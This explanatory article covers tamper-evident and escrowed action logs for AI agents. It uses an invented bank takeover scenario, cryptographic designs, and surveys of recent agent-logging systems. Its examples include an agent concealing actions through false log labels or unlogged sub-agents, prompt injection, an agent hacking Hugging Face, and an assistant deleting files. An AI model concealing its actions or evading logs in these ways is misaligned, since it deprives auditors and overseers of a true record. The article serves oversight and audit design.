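# Tamper-evident and escrowed action logs for AI agents: keeping activity confidential and open to audit

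## What an agent's action log is, and who may read it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps towards it and carries them out through other software. It can search a database, run code, send an e-mail or pay an invoice, whereas a chatbot returns text. Its action log records the tools it called, the data it read, the messages it sent and the approvals it obtained, with times and results. Companies keep such logs to find faults and settle disputes, and in some cases because the law requires it. But a good log also gathers in one place everything sensitive that the agent touched, so the file that people need in order to check the agent must also be kept from those who must not learn what it was doing.

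Tamper-evident and escrowed logs are meant to keep an agent's activity both confidential and open to audit. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes to a record, though it may not prevent them. An escrowed log is encrypted, and outsiders hold the keys, or shares of them, for use under agreed conditions. Four roles recur. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and gives it instructions, and the provider is the company that develops the model or serves it to operators. An auditor, who may be inside or outside the operator, has authority to examine the log. An ordinary viewer is anyone without that authority who encounters the agent or its results, such as a user, a counterparty or a colleague.

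The natural unit of the log is a single tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send, change, retrieve or act on information. It describes each invocation by seven things: the chain of people and agents whose authority lies behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the content behind it came from. These are reasonable fields for a log entry. An auditor who sees only "e-mail sent, 10:31" cannot tell whether a banker asked for the e-mail or the agent obeyed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in a downloaded document.

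### A takeover in eight entries

In an invented example, a company called Alder wants to buy Birch, a publicly traded competitor, and hires a bank to advise it. The bank runs an agent on a provider's model. The agent's work on the deal one morning produces eight logged actions.

| No. | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Opens Alder's letter of engagement in the deal folder |
| 2 | 09:05 | Searches the bank's client register for conflicts of interest; finds none |
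| 3 | 09:14 | Downloads Birch's share-price history from an outside data service |
| 4 | 09:40 | Runs a valuation and stores a range of offer prices |
| 5 | 10:10 | Hands the drafting of the offer letter to a sub-agent, a second agent that works under it |
| 6 | 10:25 | Asks the lead banker for permission to send the draft; she approves |
| 7 | 10:31 | E-mails the draft to Alder's law firm |
| 8 | 10:52 | Declines to answer a trader at the bank who asks why it is looking at Birch |

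Staff outside the deal must not see this. A trader who knew of the offer could buy Birch shares before the price jumped, which is insider dealing. A rumour alone could raise the price Alder has to pay. Hiding the documents would not be enough, because anyone who saw only that the agent opened a new client's folder at 09:02 and fetched Birch's prices twelve minutes later could guess most of the secret.

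The bank's compliance auditors need to see the information that the trader must not have. They want to know whether the conflict check came before the valuation, whether the lead banker approved the draft before it went out, and who received it. If Birch's share price moves suspiciously the next day, they will want every entry, including the price download and the trader's question. Only two of the eight actions leave a record outside the bank and its provider. The data service can confirm the download, and the law firm can confirm the e-mail. For the other six, an auditor depends largely on the bank's own systems.

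The principle of auditability requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it works and afterwards. It gives nobody else that right, so much can still be kept secret. It also implies that the log itself needs protection, because an intruder who could read it would learn the client's name and the offer price without breaking into the deal folder.

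### Withholding and concealing

The bank might instruct its agent "do not tell the user this" or "leave no record of this". A person who saw only the agent's replies could not tell which instruction it was following, but the two differ in who can still find out. When the agent refuses to discuss Birch with the trader, it is withholding information, and the refusal goes into the log as action 8. If the bank had told the agent to fetch the share prices without logging the download, that would be concealment, because even a fully authorised reader could not later discover the download from the log.

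An agent can conceal an action without leaving an entry out of its log. If it logs the e-mail to the law firm as "routine correspondence", it conceals the e-mail about as well as if it had logged nothing. Passing a task to a sub-agent because nobody logs the sub-agent's work conceals the task about as well too.

The AI companies' own documents on how their models should behave treat these two kinds of instruction differently. Some examples in OpenAI's public Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, are plain cases of withholding. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of them. A model that writes to a user's colleagues about changing a restaurant should mention dietary restrictions but leave out the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. When it drafts a birthday invitation for a friend who has recently stopped drinking, it should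 propose ramen and mini-golf and not mention his sobriety. In both cases, the person who gave the model the information keeps access to it.

The Spec's chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply, also covers an operator's secrets. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A bank that builds an agent on the model is in the developer's position, so it can presumably forbid the agent to discuss the deal with a trader. But the Spec also calls for honesty, which the same article summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On that reading, the agent may decline to answer the trader's question but should not claim to know nothing about Birch.

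OpenAI is more demanding about oversight. In its post announcing the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says it wants models to exercise judgement "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The change log, summarised in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), lists explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. Mowshowitz (2026), comparing the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that GPT must actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, make its actions legible, and flag any evidence that oversight has been compromised. He also notes a new rule against getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action. If a banker asked the agent to route the price download through an unlogged sub-agent, the request would come very close to what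 that rule forbids.

Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The two documents are nevertheless much the same on this point. Under the January 2026 version of the constitution, Claude may decline to share information, including an operator's instructions, but should not lie about it or undermine appropriate human oversight of AI.

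An auditor cannot yet rely very much on these rules of conduct. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec. The article also says that one of the company's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition, concedes that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. A rule of conduct gives the agent a reason to keep an honest log, but a bank that wants evidence of what happened needs a log that stays reliable when the agent breaks the rule.

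With such a log, we can tell the two instructions apart by checking whether an authorised reviewer can still learn what the agent did after it has kept its secret. The refusal to the trader passes this test, but the unlogged download and the e-mail under a false label fail.

The test works well in ordinary cases, but it depends on the authorised reviewer being the right person to know. Suppose the head of the deal team uses the agent's valuation to buy Birch shares for himself, and the compliance department reports to him. An authorised reviewer can learn everything and still nothing happens. The problem is worse if the whole bank is under suspicion, because the bank runs the agent, stores the log and decides who is authorised. The test is then meaningful only if someone other than the bank grants at least one reviewer access.

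The user may also have a right to know. Surapani and colleagues hold that a consequential action should be traceable to a human being, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge by them afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. A trader at the bank has no right to hear about the takeover. But if the same bank's agent rejected a customer's loan application, an auditor's access to the log would hardly help the customer contest the decision. OpenAI itself proposed, in earlier guidance on agents, that users get a ledger of what the agent did for them. Whether an agent may properly withhold information therefore depends on whom it withholds it from, which can't be determined from any property of the log.

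The test can also miss lies. If the agent told the trader that the bank had no interest in Birch, and the log accurately recorded that answer, a reviewer could learn exactly what the agent did, but the trader would still have been deceived. The test detects only evasion of oversight, so the rules about honesty have to cover deception of the person in the conversation.

### Five properties of a good log

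A log must meet several separate requirements for a reviewer to learn what the agent did, and it may meet some but fail badly at others.

- Integrity: nobody can change, reorder or remove an entry after it enters the log without a checker being able to notice.
- Completeness: every relevant action has an entry, and an auditor who searches for certain entries receives all that match.
- Confidentiality: people without authority cannot learn what the log contains, and that includes what they could infer from times, sizes or the names of tools.
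- Availability to auditors: authorised auditors can in fact obtain the records, in readable form and soon enough to act on them, even if somebody would prefer that they did not.
- Accountability of the auditors: the auditors' own access leaves a record that others can check, and an auditor who misuses it faces consequences.

Integrity and completeness are easy to confuse because a failure of either can leave the same gap in the log. The entry for the noon price download may be missing because the bank deleted it, which is a failure of integrity, or because the agent's software never wrote it, in which case the log can mislead even if its integrity is perfect. Confidentiality and availability conflict, since the bank could best protect the log's contents by encrypting it and destroying the key, but then nobody could audit it. E-mailing the log to the whole staff would solve that problem by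 giving up confidentiality. Accountability matters for auditors too, because a compliance officer who reads the entry for the valuation learns the offer price and could use it to buy Birch shares.

Most of the designs use the same few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a very different one, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The signer computes the signature from the record with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. Public-key encryption also uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a record with the public key, but only the holder of the private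 key can decrypt it. For example, the bank's software could encrypt each log entry with the compliance department's public key as it writes the entry, and would then be unable to read its own log.

Hashes and signatures cannot ensure that a log is accurate or complete. If the agent records a false valuation, a hash makes later changes to the entry detectable and a signature shows who vouched for it, but neither corrects the valuation or supplies a missing entry. A plain hash also does not reliably hide the record. Anyone who suspected that an entry consisted of the name of a takeover target could hash the name of every listed company and look for a match. Where secrecy matters, designers therefore mix a random number into the record before hashing it. The result is a commitment, a short value that fixes the content without revealing it.

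### Who might cheat

A claim that a log is secure means little unless it specifies whom the log is secure against. The most obvious threat is the agent itself, which may omit an action, describe it misleadingly or act through a route that nobody logs, even if it intends no harm. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Surapani and colleagues also do not treat the main agent as a trusted decision-maker. They would check each action it proposes against the agent's identity, its delegated authority and the origin of the content behind the action.

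The operator has more power over the log than the agent does, and often a stronger motive to tamper with it. After a scandal, the bank would want the record of the price download to disappear. The provider usually receives the text the model works on, which here includes Alder's letter of engagement, so it could leak the deal. It could also play down a fault in its own model. An outside custodian that stores the log or a copy of it may read it, lose it, or secretly give it to someone. An auditor may trade on what the log reveals, or use a narrow investigation as a pretext for reading everything.

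Outside attackers can target the log or the agent. A thief who breaks into the log gets a guide to the bank's secrets. An attacker who wants to steer the agent can plant instructions in material it will read, which is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues point out that an e-mail inbox is both a tool for the agent and a source of text from strangers. There are many such openings. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Any of these parties may also collude, and a design that withstands a dishonest bank or a dishonest custodian acting alone may fail when the two work together.

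The rival designs differ mainly in who is trusted with the record. The operator can keep the log and use cryptography to make its own edits detectable, which suits a bank that expects to have to prove its honesty later. People who distrust the operator would have an outsider write the log, store it, or at least sign its current state. Others would avoid trusting any single party by having the operator keep the log encrypted and requiring several outsiders to cooperate to decrypt it. Some would show reviewers only totals or verdicts, because they think most oversight doesn't require reading Alder's letter. Another option is to show each class of reader its own portion of the log. Critics of all these designs suspect that a record of everything an agent does is itself a hazard, and that a bank might do better to record less and delete it sooner.

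## Logs the operator keeps, built so that edits show

The bank could keep the takeover log on its own servers. It already holds everything in the log, so no outsider would have to learn about Birch, and no outside custodian could leak or lose the file. But a bank with something to hide could edit the file after a scandal. People who favour operator-held logs accept this, but say the bank can write the log so that edits show if someone else holds a few bytes to compare it with.

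Several recent systems for AI agents start from this idea, and it has some commercial appeal. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Brian Kuan, who wrote the open-source logging package of that name, says agent vendors volunteer to keep a log they cannot edit "because it closes deals". When a customer's security team asks what an agent did with its data, the vendor can hand over a file the customer can test, instead of only its own account. The value of that test depends on how the vendor builds the file and who else holds part of the evidence.

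### Chaining the entries

Most of these systems use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and h₀ is an agreed starting value. When the agent opens Alder's letter at 09:02, the bank's recorder computes h₁ from h₀ and entry 1. At the 09:05 conflict check, it computes h₂ from h₁ and entry 2, and so on until the refusal to the trader at 10:52 gives h₈. This final hash depends on all eight entries and their order. With SHA-256, which most of these systems use, it is 32 bytes long.

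If a banker later changes entry 3 so that the agent seems to have downloaded another company's share prices, the recomputed h₃ no longer matches the stored one, and neither does any hash after it. Deleting an entry or swapping two entries has the same effect. Anyone who has the file can check it without a key or the bank's permission.

Proving a single entry with the chain is awkward. To confirm that entry 5 belongs under h₈, an auditor needs h₄ and entries 5 to 8, or at least their hashes. That is easy with eight entries, but a busy agent may produce millions, and the proof grows in proportion to the number of entries.

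### Short proofs from a tree

A Merkle tree gives much shorter proofs. The recorder hashes each of the eight entries to get L1 to L8. It hashes these in pairs to get L12, L34, L56 and L78, then hashes those in pairs to get L1234 and L5678. One last hash gives the root, R8 = H(L1234, L5678). The root changes if anybody alters, removes or reorders an entry, so it can serve as the log's fingerprint, as h₈ can in the chain.

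Suppose a regulator holds R8 and needs to see only entry 5, which records the agent handing the drafting to a sub-agent. The bank sends that entry with an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes L6, L78 and L1234. The regulator checks the proof in four steps.

1. Hash entry 5 to get L5.
2. Hash L5 with L6 to get L56.
3. Hash L56 with L78 to get L5678.
4. Hash L1234 with L5678 and compare the result with R8.

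If the result matches, entry 5 is the fifth entry in the log with that root. To pass off a different entry, the bank would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

The regulator may also want to check that the bank has only added to the log since the last visit. Suppose the regulator saved the fingerprint at 10:25, when the log had six entries and the root was R6 = H(L1234, L56). At 10:52 the bank presents the eight-entry root, R8, with a consistency proof of L1234, L56 and L78. The regulator computes H(L1234, L56), which must equal R6, and H(L1234, H(L56, L78)), which must equal R8. If the bank had removed the price download between 10:25 and 10:52, L1234 would have changed, and no three hashes could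 satisfy both equations.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree that yields both kinds of proof. By their figures, the proof for one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events would be perhaps 800 MB with a hash chain, compared with 3 KB in their prototype. The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when they moved the signing of fingerprints elsewhere.

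Their design also lets an auditor who asks for every e-mail the agent sent check that the bank has returned them all. Each entry carries attributes, such as "e-mail", and each branching point of the tree carries a summary of the attributes below it, which the hashes also cover. If the summary at L1234 shows no e-mails in the first four entries, the bank can leave that half of the tree out of its answer and still prove that it contains none. The search is complete only if the attributes are right. If the agent logged an e-mail as "routine correspondence", the search would miss it even though the proof was valid.

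### What survives a break-in

The chain and the tree can reveal edits only if someone has kept an old fingerprint. If an intruder takes over the recording machine before anyone has collected one, he can alter the entries and recompute every hash. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) presents a method meant to protect entries written before such a break-in. The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, was published in 1999.

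The recording machine starts with a secret key, K₁, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. The recorder uses K₁ to compute a message authentication code for entry 1, which is a tag that nobody can produce without the key. It then computes the next key and destroys the old one, and it repeats this after every entry:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), then delete Kᵢ

A hash is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. Someone who finds K₆ can therefore work out K₇ but not K₅. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier keys forward security. The trusted machine still has K₁, so it can derive every later key and check every tag. Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper whose first version also dates from 1998, studied message authentication schemes with forward security and applied them to access logs on machines that may be broken into.

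An intruder who enters the bank's recorder at 10:15, after entry 5, finds K₆ in its memory. He cannot change entry 3, the price download at 09:14, because he cannot compute a new tag for it. He can delete entries 3 to 5, but he cannot replace them or continue the log from entry 2, because both require K₃. At its next contact with the recorder, the trusted machine will detect that entries are missing. Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key for each entry from these keys, so the intruder cannot read the old entries either.

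Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the method has limits. The intruder controls what the recorder writes from 10:15 onwards. If he arrives after the machine has written entry 5 but before it has replaced K₅, he can forge that entry too. Cryptography cannot stop him from deleting the whole file. To prevent that, the bank would need something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. If the bank had a fast and permanent connection to the trusted machine, it could send each entry there and would not need the scheme. They therefore present it as a compromise for machines that report only from time to time, and how often those machines should report depends on how often the bank expects a break-in.

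The scheme gives very little protection against the bank itself. A dishonest bank controls the recorder from the start and could secretly keep K₁ instead of deleting it. Sharing the key with an outside auditor doesn't fully solve this, because anyone who can check these tags can also forge them. Crosby and Wallach similarly object that forward security assumes the logging machine is honest until it fails. They prefer to assume that whoever runs the log may cheat from the first entry.

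### Rewriting, cutting and splitting the log

A bank that holds the entries, hashes and signing keys can cheat in any of three ways and still produce a file that passes its own checks.

The bank can rewrite the log. To hide the price download, it deletes entry 3, renumbers the later entries and recomputes the hashes, which leaves a valid chain of seven entries. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because the bank can sign the new hashes with the same key. The bank can also cut off the end of the log. If it removes the e-mail and the trader's question, the first six entries still form a valid chain. Or it can keep two versions and show all eight entries to its compliance auditors but only seven to the regulator. This is called a split view, and neither the auditors nor the regulator can detect it alone.

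In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much tampering each layer of protection catches. Their recorder stores each agent action as a structured entry, chains the entries, groups them into batches with a Merkle tree for each, and periodically writes a fingerprint to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no successor to expose the change. Sealed batches caught those too. The system caught all of the split views with the outside fingerprint and none without it.

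The perfect scores for detecting edits and deletions can easily mislead, because the tamperer in those tests changed an entry but left the later hashes and the sealed batches as they were, as a clumsy intruder might. A bank that recomputed the hashes and batches would pass both checks, and only the fingerprint outside its control would reveal the change.

An independent witness can expose later edits by storing or signing the log's current fingerprint. According to Help Net Security, the witness for halo-record needs to store only two values, the number of records and the hash at the head of the chain. If a witness stored "8" and h₈ at 11:00, the bank could no longer drop the price download or the last two entries, or show the regulator a second version, without producing a mismatch with the witness's record. The witness would learn nothing about Birch, although frequent reports would reveal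 how busy the agent was. The argument for a witness is right, although Kuan has an interest in it because he hopes to fund his work by running such a service.

The timing of the reports also determines what the bank can prove. The auditors want to confirm that the lead banker approved the draft at 10:25, before it went out at 10:31. If the witness collects a fingerprint only at midnight, the bank could invent an approval at any time before then and date it 10:25. If the witness received a fingerprint covering entry 6 at 10:28, and the law firm's mail server confirms that the draft arrived at 10:31, nobody can have added the approval after the draft went out.

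Posting fingerprints more often costs more, at least on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each posting requires and projected the total fees for 100,000 events. By their estimate, posting a fingerprint after every 100 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. On the cheaper network, posting after every ten events would cost about $23 in total, and after every thousand about 23 cents. At one event per second, the time between fingerprints would range from ten seconds to about 17 minutes.

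Those intervals would not work for logging the takeover. The agent took eight actions in 110 minutes, so a batch that closed only after 100 events would still have been open at lunchtime, and the bank could have rewritten the whole morning's log. Batches for an agent that acts rarely also need to close after a set time.

A blockchain is only one place to put the fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements, which differ mainly in whom an outsider has to trust.

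| Where the fingerprint goes | What an outsider must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the operator | The operator | Does not apply |
| A summary file that the operator signs | The signing key | Whose signature counts |
| A shared transparency log | The company that runs the log | Which log to use |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use |
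| A public blockchain | That the chain keeps running and its entries stay final | Nothing about where to store fingerprints |

They concede that a bank and a regulator who already know each other may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping authority, which are cheaper and simpler. The blockchain is useful when two organisations have a dispute before agreeing on a neutral party. This could happen if the bank's agent delegated work to another company's agent, but it hardly applies to Alder's takeover.

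### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as a specification in 2013. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority, but a careless or hacked authority may issue one to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, public logs record certificates in Merkle trees. Anyone can request proof that a log contains a certificate or that entries have only been added to it. Observers can also compare the fingerprints they have received, a practice called gossip, to detect a log that shows different versions to different people.

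Zhang (2026) writes in *Right to History* that the system now protects billions of certificates, and that engineers have reused its structure for directories of encryption keys and for distributing modules of the Go programming language. This record suggests that Merkle logs are fast and robust enough for a bank's agents.

The track record of certificate logs probably doesn't carry over fully to confidential logs, which lack the many interested readers who make a public log useful. Entries in a certificate log are public, so the owner of a website can look for certificates in the site's name that the owner never requested. If the bank logged a false valuation, outsiders who held only fingerprints could confirm that nobody had changed the entry since, but they could not tell that it was false.

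Gossip also needs several parties who hold fingerprints and compare them. Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass each new fingerprint to auditors at once, and they want each one checked by at least one auditor, though no single auditor has to check them all. A certificate log has plenty of potential observers, but the bank's log might have only the compliance department and a regulator, who may rarely talk to each other. A single witness that both consult is probably more realistic.

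### Hiding the content

A fingerprint reveals almost nothing, but auditors and witnesses sometimes receive whole records in which hashes replace the sensitive values. A reader can recover such a value by guessing, as with the names of listed companies. If entry 1 contains a plain hash of the client's name, a trader with a list of the bank's 10,000 clients can hash every name on an ordinary laptop and find the match in a fraction of a second.

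*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard format for agent logs, has this weakness. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and requires plain SHA-256 hashes instead, including a hash of the parameters that the agent sends to each tool. It also prescribes a standard way to write out the data before hashing, so that different companies get the same hash from the same data. This makes it easier for a trader to test guesses. The draft states that the hash of an action's full content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". That is true for a long letter that nobody could guess, but a client's name could be recovered by guessing. The draft partly acknowledges this elsewhere, when it tells companies to identify records that contain personal data "even in hashed form".

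A commitment removes the weakness. The recorder draws a fresh 32-byte random number r, called a salt, for the client's name m and logs

c = H(r, m)

The trader can still try all 10,000 names, but he would also have to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The commitment c also binds the bank, which cannot later find another name and salt that give the same value. The bank must keep the salt out of the log that others see and use a new one for each entry. If it reused a salt, two entries about the same client would have the same commitment, and a reader could link them.

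Commitments allow selective disclosure. The recorder can commit separately to the recipient, the time and the attachment of the e-mail in entry 7. If a regulator needs to know only who received the draft, the bank reveals the law firm's name and the salt for that field. The regulator recomputes the commitment and checks the entry's inclusion proof without learning anything about the price.

Encryption gives similar control over whole entries. The Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then derives a key for each event from the batch key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' example, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only the keys to those three and cannot derive any others from them. He can confirm that each decrypted entry matches its hash in the log. But if a court forces the operator to surrender a batch key, that key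 decrypts every event in the batch, so Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the protection as one for cooperative audits.

Schneier and Kelsey described a similar feature in 1998. Each entry's encryption key depends partly on the entry's type, so a reader who misstates the type to get around their permissions receives a key that doesn't work.

A log that hides its values can still reveal sensitive information. The Flight Recorder's records show the tool's name and the time in the clear, and Sharif's format requires both. Even if a commitment replaced every name, the order and timing of the first few actions could suggest a takeover. Halo-record keeps a redacted summary of each value and removes secrets by matching patterns common in passwords and personal data, but the name of a takeover target probably wouldn't match one. The bank would be wise to give the witness only fingerprints and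 to treat even the hashed records as confidential.

### How the agent systems use these parts

The systems that people have built for agents combine the same components, and their claims differ mostly in whom they expect to cheat.

Zhang considers a person who runs agents on her own computer, where nobody else keeps a log. He argues that she has a right to a complete and verifiable history of what the agents did on her behalf. His software, PunkGo, places a small trusted program between the agents and the log. The program checks whether an agent may perform an action, deducts the action from a budget, and records it in a Merkle tree like the one Certificate Transparency uses. In one test, Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, and the altered entry failed verification against the original root. At 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.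 The current version took 19 milliseconds to produce one because it first loads every hash in the tree, and Zhang found tests with 100,000 entries impractical.

PunkGo protects the log from the agents but, as Zhang acknowledges, not from the computer's administrator, who could stop the program and rebuild the tree. That limit is reasonable for someone monitoring her own agent, since she has no motive to deceive herself, but less so at the bank, where the administrators are among the main suspects. For such cases, Zhang proposes combining trusted hardware with fingerprints stored elsewhere. PunkGo can export signed fingerprints but does not yet have a system for comparing them.

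Sharif's draft, *Agent Audit Trail*, would matter more as a standard, because many companies might then build logs that the same tools could check. The IETF's page lists the March version as an individual draft outside any of the organisation's publication streams. The August revision expires in February 2027. Each record must contain the hash of the one before it, and a session that closes properly ends with a hash over the whole chain. But signatures are optional, and the draft only recommends storing the final hash in a separate append-only system. A bank could therefore follow every mandatory rule and still rewrite its log unnoticed.

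The revision adds a rule that if the agent's software refuses an action, it must log the refusal before the action would have run, because an entry written later cannot show that any check took place. For high-risk systems, the draft extends this to every action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. The e-mail to the law firm would then produce one record of the authorisation and another of the result. The chain fixes the order of these records but not when the software wrote them, so proving that the authorisation came first still requires an outside timestamp or a witness.

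Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, offer a scale for comparing such systems.

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds the individual entries.
- Level 2: hashes link the entries, so a change to one invalidates the links after it.
- Level 3: digital signatures cover entries or batches, so that third parties can verify them without relying on the original system.

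The scale shows how little many systems do. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any cryptographic protection for their records. But the top level overstates the protection if the operator holds the signing key, because a third party can then verify that the bank signed the log but not that it signed the same log last week. The scale also leaves out independent witnesses, although for an auditor who distrusts the bank, a Level 2 log with a witness would be better evidence than a Level 3 log without one.

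Nian and colleagues also show that an unaltered log can be useless for a particular question. If an agent needs approval before it sends an offer letter, but no record has a field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied. The Flight Recorder is designed to avoid this, with eight fields for each action, including the human approval, the effects and any delegation from another agent. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid companies to log it. In a simulated investigation, a text search of ordinary logs for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, of which one was correct. A search of the structured fields returned only the correct entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the scenarios and the searches, so the advantage will probably be smaller in real investigations.

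Speed is no longer a serious objection, as the published timings show.

| System | What the timing covers | Median per action |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, in Nian and colleagues | Intercepting a tool call, scanning it for risks and applying the operator's rules | 8.3 milliseconds |
| PunkGo, in Zhang | Checking permission and budget, storing the entry and updating the tree | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds |
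| Flight Recorder, in Bindschaedler and colleagues | Structuring, hashing and batching the entry | 0.05 milliseconds |

The figures can't be used to rank the systems, because they measure different work on different machines. Aegis is a firewall that decides whether each tool call may go ahead, and the tamper-evident record is only part of what it produces. Nian and colleagues point out that the language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so a delay of 8.3 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable. The Flight Recorder's entries take up 512 bytes each, or about half a gigabyte for a million actions, compared with 272 bytes each for a plain log. For heavier loads, Bindschaedler and colleagues point to recent work on fast tamper-evident logging that uses eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the core of Linux.

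### What an auditor still has to trust

An auditor who accepts the bank's log has to trust the recorder, because hashes cannot supply a missing entry or correct a false one. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, and PunkGo records whatever result an agent reports without checking that it is true.

The auditor must also trust at least one outsider. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they insist that somebody ask for the proofs, because tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. The assumption of incorruptibility becomes fairly weak if the bank pays the witness and can replace it at will. The remaining technical assumptions, that nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash, look much safer.

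Finally, the bank has to keep the entries and hand them over. Kuan mentions the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, the company said it could recover only some of the agent's logs. A fingerprint cannot restore lost entries. If the bank destroyed the contents of the takeover log, the witness could still prove that eight records had existed by 11:00, but the auditors could not find out what was in them.

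## Records written or held by an outside party

Fingerprints and witnesses protect a false or incomplete log as well as an accurate one. Some designers therefore consider a log weak evidence if the party under examination keeps it, whatever cryptography it uses, and want an outsider to write the record or at least hold it.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that an outside party should write the record of an agent's actions. Commercial tools for monitoring agents collect their data inside the agent's own process or elsewhere in the operator's systems. If a planted instruction takes over the agent, the misbehaving code also reports on its own behavior, and an operator with something to hide can edit the report before anyone else receives it. Outside witnesses were already used around 3000 BCE, when they pressed their seals into Mesopotamian commercial contracts, and notaries and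 court reporters still do comparable work. A recent model is Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report a lost tag's position in encrypted form that only the tag's owner can read. In Figuera's scheme, the services that an agent calls report on the agent, as the iPhones report on the tag.

Comparing the data service to a notary is a little generous, because a notary has no stake in the contract, while the data service has sold something to the bank and may want to keep it as a customer.

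### Writing the record and holding it

An outside party that observes an agent's actions can write a record that contradicts the operator's. One that only stores the operator's account can prove that nobody has changed it since it arrived, but not that it was true when it arrived.

| What the bank does | If outsiders write their own records | If a custodian holds the bank's record |
|---|---|---|
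| Omits the price download | The data service's record shows it | The custodian never hears of it |
| Logs the e-mail as "routine correspondence" | The law firm's record shows what arrived | The custodian stores the false label |
| Edits an entry the next day | The outsiders' records stay as they were | The custodian's copy shows the original |
| Runs a valuation on its own computers | No outsider sees it | The custodian stores whatever the bank reports |

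Outside parties can make their own records of only the download and the e-mail. A custodian could store all eight entries but would have to rely on the bank for their accuracy.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Figuera's protocol, Sello, has four kinds of participant: the owner who deploys the agent, the agent, the services it calls, and public Merkle logs that independent witnesses co-sign. The owner may run the agent on another company's computers, and Sello should work even if that company and the agent both cheat. The agent identifies itself to each service with an authorisation token, a small signed file showing that the agent has permission to act.

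Suppose the data service in the takeover had adopted Sello. When the agent requests Birch's share prices at 09:14, the service takes six steps.

1. It checks the signature on the agent's token.
2. It supplies the prices, or refuses to.
3. It writes a short record containing the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the reply.
4. It encrypts the record with the owner's public key, which it takes from the token.
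5. It signs the encrypted record, together with a readable header, using its own private key.
6. It submits the result, called a receipt, to a public log, which returns an inclusion proof.

In symbols:

receipt = Sign(service's private key, header, Encrypt(owner's public key, record))

The header identifies the service's key and the log, and it contains a hash of the token. To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner hashes the same token and requests the receipts containing that hash from each log. The owner checks that each receipt came from the log named in its header, verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, and verifies the signature. If every check passes, the owner decrypts the record. Neither the agent nor the company running it has a key that could produce a valid receipt.

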